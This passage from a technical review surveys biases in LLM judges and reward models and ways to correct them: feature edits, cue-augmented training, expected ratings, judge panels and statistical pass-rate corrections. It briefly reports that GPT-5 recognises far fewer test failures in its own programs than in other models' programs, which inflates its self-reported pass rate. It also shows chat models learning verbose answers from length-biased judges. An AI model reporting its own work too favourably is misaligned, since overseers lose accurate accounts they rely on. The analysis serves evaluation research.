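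The table shows the average accuracy of five reward models, in per cent. The third column gives accuracy after further training on augmented preference data, the stronger of the two training methods that Liu and colleagues compared.

| Benchmark | Original | Further training | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard level | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
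| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

We can't tell from these gains whether the edits removed the biases or reversed them, because the cue favours the worse answer in all three tests. The extreme case is Arena-StyleConflict, which Liu and colleagues built only from pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. A judge that always picked the shorter answer would be 100% accurate. On this benchmark, BiasReducer edited one Qwen-based model with λ = 1.5 for length. That edit alone would turn a preference for length into a penalty half as strong.

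The 2-point limit restricts such edits. For GRM-8B, a Llama-based reward model, an edit with λ = 1 raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 22.8 points but exceeded the limit, so the software chose a smaller edit that raised it by only 9.2. Another weakness of the selection rule is that it looks for any cue that the score depends on, whether or not the score should depend on it. It could still choose the length edit in a dataset where longer answers really are better.

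Training chat models with the edited scores gives better evidence that the edits preserve useful judgment. Liu and colleagues trained two small models, each once with the original version of a reward model and once with the edited version, then had Claude Sonnet 5 grade their answers to 100 new prompts. The share of needlessly long answers was lower with the edited version, falling from 74% to 58% for a Qwen model and from 70% to 55% for a Llama model. Quality on a 10-point scale rose from 4.29 to 4.53 for Qwen and was nearly unchanged for Llama (4.02 and 4.01). Because Claude is also a language-model judge, human raters should check at least the quality scores.

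The decoder, the encoder's partner network, also assigns a direction to each feature. In one comparison, using that direction instead of C raised accuracy by an average of only 0.4 to 0.6 points, so finding the direction that represents a cue is not enough to correct the score. But C includes whatever tends to accompany the cue in natural answers, so an edit for length may also remove some of the credit for useful detail.

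### Training on pairs with added cues

Zhou and colleagues corrected judges by training them on harder examples, an approach close to counterfactual data augmentation. They had GPT-4o add bad answers to ordinary preference pairs. These answers contained subtle errors and displayed a cue, such as a confident tone. They then had GPT-4o check whether the preferred answer was still better, and discarded the 11.9% of examples that failed.

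A judge that writes text first imitates reasoning by GPT-4o on 100 examples per cue. It then practises on the pairs by reinforcement learning, earning a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, with a deduction of 0.5 for output in the wrong format. A reward model instead learns to score the preferred answer above all the bad ones at once. Its training minimises

−log( exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(sᵢ/τ) )

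where s⁺ is the score of the preferred answer, the sum covers all the answers, and τ is 0.5. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2, an ordinary bad answer 1 and a bad answer with a cue 1.8. The fraction is 0.55 and the loss 0.59. If the score of the answer with the cue falls to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.17.

The table compares judges trained with and without the extra answers. "Flipped" is the share of correct verdicts that became wrong when Zhou and colleagues added a cue. All figures are percentages.

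| Judge | Extra answers | Flipped | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, writes text | No | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 80.4 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| Qwen, writes text | Yes | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 |
| Qwen, reward model | No | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 | 89.9 | 60.9 | 71.0 | 69.8 |
| Qwen, reward model | Yes | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 90.6 | 58.3 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
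| Llama, reward model | No | 31.2 | 79.8 | 60.0 | 89.4 | 60.6 | 72.1 | 67.3 |
| Llama, reward model | Yes | 9.3 | 77.2 | 83.7 | 89.9 | 56.6 | 73.0 | 70.1 |

The training roughly halved the share of flipped verdicts for the judge that writes text and cut it by about two thirds for the reward models. The reward models' training objective also changed, but the extra answers accounted for most of the reduction. When Zhou and colleagues added those answers under the old objective, the Qwen reward model's share of flipped verdicts fell from 33.3% to 14.4%.

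Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training largely preserves general judging ability. That is fair for the reward models, which improved on three of the four general benchmarks and lost 2.6 to 4 points on the fourth, JudgeBench. The judge that writes text lost 0.7 to 3.7 points on all four. It is still much better than the untrained Qwen model, which scored 68.3% on RewardBench, but that improvement comes from ordinary training.

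The accuracy columns suggest overcorrection. After training with the extra answers, all three judges were 5 to 6.5 points more accurate with cues than without them. The same altered pairs lowered the accuracy of the other judges by 8 to 20 points, so they were not simply easier. In the extra training answers, stylistic cues always accompany errors, so a judge can learn to treat a confident tone or a citation as evidence against an answer. This would raise its score on JudgeBiasBench, which adds such cues only to the worse answer. Researchers could prevent this by adding the cue to the better answer in half of the training pairs, and could test both cases separately, as Lukassen and colleagues did with citations.

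### Reading the score differently

Users who cannot change a judge may still be able to get more information from its output, for example by replacing its most likely rating with its expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. Wang and colleagues tested this with judges that scored single answers from 1 to 9 without an explanation. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

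Nearly all of this gain comes from breaking ties. Llama's most likely ratings tied on 35% of pairs, and a tie counts as half a correct answer. The expected rating was right on 69% of these pairs, 19 points above the 50% credited for ties. This accounts for about 6.7 points (0.35 × 19) of the 7.1-point gain. For GPT-4o, the same calculation accounts for 3.7 of the 4 points.

The expected rating makes scores more precise by recovering information that the printed rating loses, but it does not make them less biased, because any shift in the underlying probabilities remains. It also reflects shifts too small to change the printed rating, so a flattering label can decide a comparison that would otherwise have been a tie.

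Probabilities help correct position bias when users average them over both orders of the answers. If a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 30% when it comes second, the two verdicts contradict each other and produce a tie, but the average probability is 60%, a slight preference for A. Averaging cancels the bias exactly if position adds a fixed amount to the probability of whichever answer comes first, but some bias remains if the effect depends on the answers.

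LAGER, a method presented at NeurIPS 2025, combines scores from several layers of the judge instead of using only the last. This should help when the last layers distort a sound judgment, as some of the formatters in judge circuits may do. It is less likely to help when the cue has already changed the middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering at layer 15 lowered scores about as much as the bad reviews did, so later layers would probably carry the same bias into the combined score.

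### Shared errors in a panel of judges

Averaging several judges removes the errors peculiar to each one but not the errors they share. Suppose three judges overrate a long-winded system by 8, 4 and 3 percentage points. Each judge has the same 5-point bias toward length, plus an individual error of +3, −1 or −2 points. The individual errors cancel in the average, which leaves the 5-point length bias unchanged.

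Shared errors on individual answers also limit how much a panel reduces noise. If n judges have errors of equal variance σ² and every pair of judges has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With the average correlation of 0.21 that Hossain and colleagues measured, the average score of ten judges has an error variance of 0.29σ², compared with 0.1σ² if their errors were independent. Ten judges are therefore worth about 3.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than 5. A constant shift in favour of one system adds further error that these figures leave out, because correlation does not measure it.

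A panel might remove a bias that affects some judges much more than others. Among the stronger general-purpose judges that Zhou and colleagues tested, changing the order of the answers flipped 25.4% of Kimi K2's correct verdicts but only 7.9% of DeepSeek-R1's and 9.1% of o4-mini's, so the other two could often outvote Kimi K2. A panel offers less protection against the bias toward attractive formatting, which flipped at least 12% of correct verdicts for each of the 18 judges tested.

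The October 2026 paper *Judging the Judges* (not the study of prompting strategies with the same title) used pairs of judges to train a chat model from Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions. The judges scored the model's answers against a list of criteria. After training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone, the model scored 0.296 on HealthBench, and after training with DeepSeek-V3.1 alone, it scored 0.338. Averaging the two judges' scores during training gave 0.307, worse than using DeepSeek-V3.1 alone.

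It worked better to discard answers whose two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. The software set each such answer's reward to the average reward of the other answers to the same question, so that the answer did not influence training. This affected about 5% of answers and raised the score to 0.347.

The researchers also weighted judges by confidence, using

weight = 1 / (1 + variance of the judge's rating probabilities)

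If one judge gives a 4 with zero variance, its weight is 1. If another has an expected rating of 2 and a variance of 1, its weight is 0.5, and the combined rating is (4 + 0.5 · 2) / 1.5 ≈ 3.3. Weighting alone gave a score of 0.330 with DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, no better than DeepSeek alone. The best ensemble reached 0.364 on HealthBench. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a negligible difference. GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so an ensemble that includes it may have trained the chat model to score well with that particular grader.

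Neither method can detect an error that both judges make confidently. The lengths of the trained model's answers suggest such an error:

| Judge used in training | Average length in characters | Answers that reached the 4,000-character limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,742 | 97.0% |

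Adding an explicit length penalty to training with GPT-4o mini reduced the average length to 1,815 characters and raised the HealthBench score from 0.296 to 0.314. Most of the extra text was therefore unnecessary, although some may be useful because medical answers often need detail. When all available judges share a bias, a correction aimed at the cue is likely to work better than adding more judges.

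### Correcting the reported rate

A statistical correction leaves every verdict as it is and adjusts only the total. It requires the judge's sensitivity, the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad answers that it fails. These are the q₁ and q₀ of the earlier formula for a reported win rate. Solving that formula for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

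Suppose people have labelled some answers, and on those answers the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If the judge passes 60% of a new system's answers, the estimated true pass rate is (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.50.

The estimate is less certain than the observed rate. With n judged answers, and m₁ good and m₀ bad answers in the labelled set, its variance is approximately

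[p(1 − p)/n + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

where p is the observed rate and θ the estimated true rate. With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the 95% interval around 50% is about ±10 percentage points. Judging a million answers would only narrow it to about ±9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

The main assumption is that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new system's answers as on the labelled ones. If the new system writes long, confident answers and the judge is biased toward them, the judge will pass more of the bad ones. Suppose its specificity for this system is 0.6. The true rate is then (0.60 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.40, and the corrected figure of 50% is 10 points too high.

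Such a correction can also make a wrong comparison look more convincing. Suppose an older system has a true rate of 45% and the judge's specificity for it is 0.7, so the judge passes 57% of its answers. The new system has a true rate of 40%, but the judge passes 60% of its answers. Applying the same correction to both gives 45% for the older system and 50% for the new one, which widens the new system's false lead from 3 points to 5. Using one sensitivity and one specificity for every system cannot fix a wrong ranking, because the formula gives a higher result for a higher observed rate.

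Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 recognised 98% of the test failures in unrelated models' programs but only 62% of those in its own. If its own programs really passed 80% of tests and it recognised every pass, it would report a pass rate of 87.6%. A correction based on its error rate on the other models' programs would lower this only to 87.3%.

The safest solution is to have people label a random sample of the new system's own answers. Researchers can then combine the labels with the judge's verdicts:

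estimate = human pass rate in the sample + b · (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate in the sample)

Statisticians call methods of this kind prediction-powered inference. The term in brackets adjusts for a sample that happens to be easier or harder than the rest, and b sets how much to rely on the judge. Suppose the judge passes 60% of 1,000 answers. In a random sample of 100 of them, the judge passes 62% and people pass 42%. With b = 0.5, the estimate is 0.42 + 0.5 · (0.60 − 0.62) = 0.41, close to the true rate of 40%. The method works without anyone knowing that the specificity has fallen to 0.6.

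A weak judge adds little to such an estimate. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, the 100 labels are worth about 130 labels used without it, given the best choice of b (0.5). With b = 1, the judge adds nothing. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the same 100 labels would be worth about 360. A biased judge can therefore still reduce the human labelling needed, but by less as its errors grow.

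The estimate also reflects the labellers' preferences. If they pass too many long answers, it will be too high for a long-winded system, however carefully researchers combine the numbers. Labellers can reduce this problem by checking facts or running code instead of giving an overall impression.
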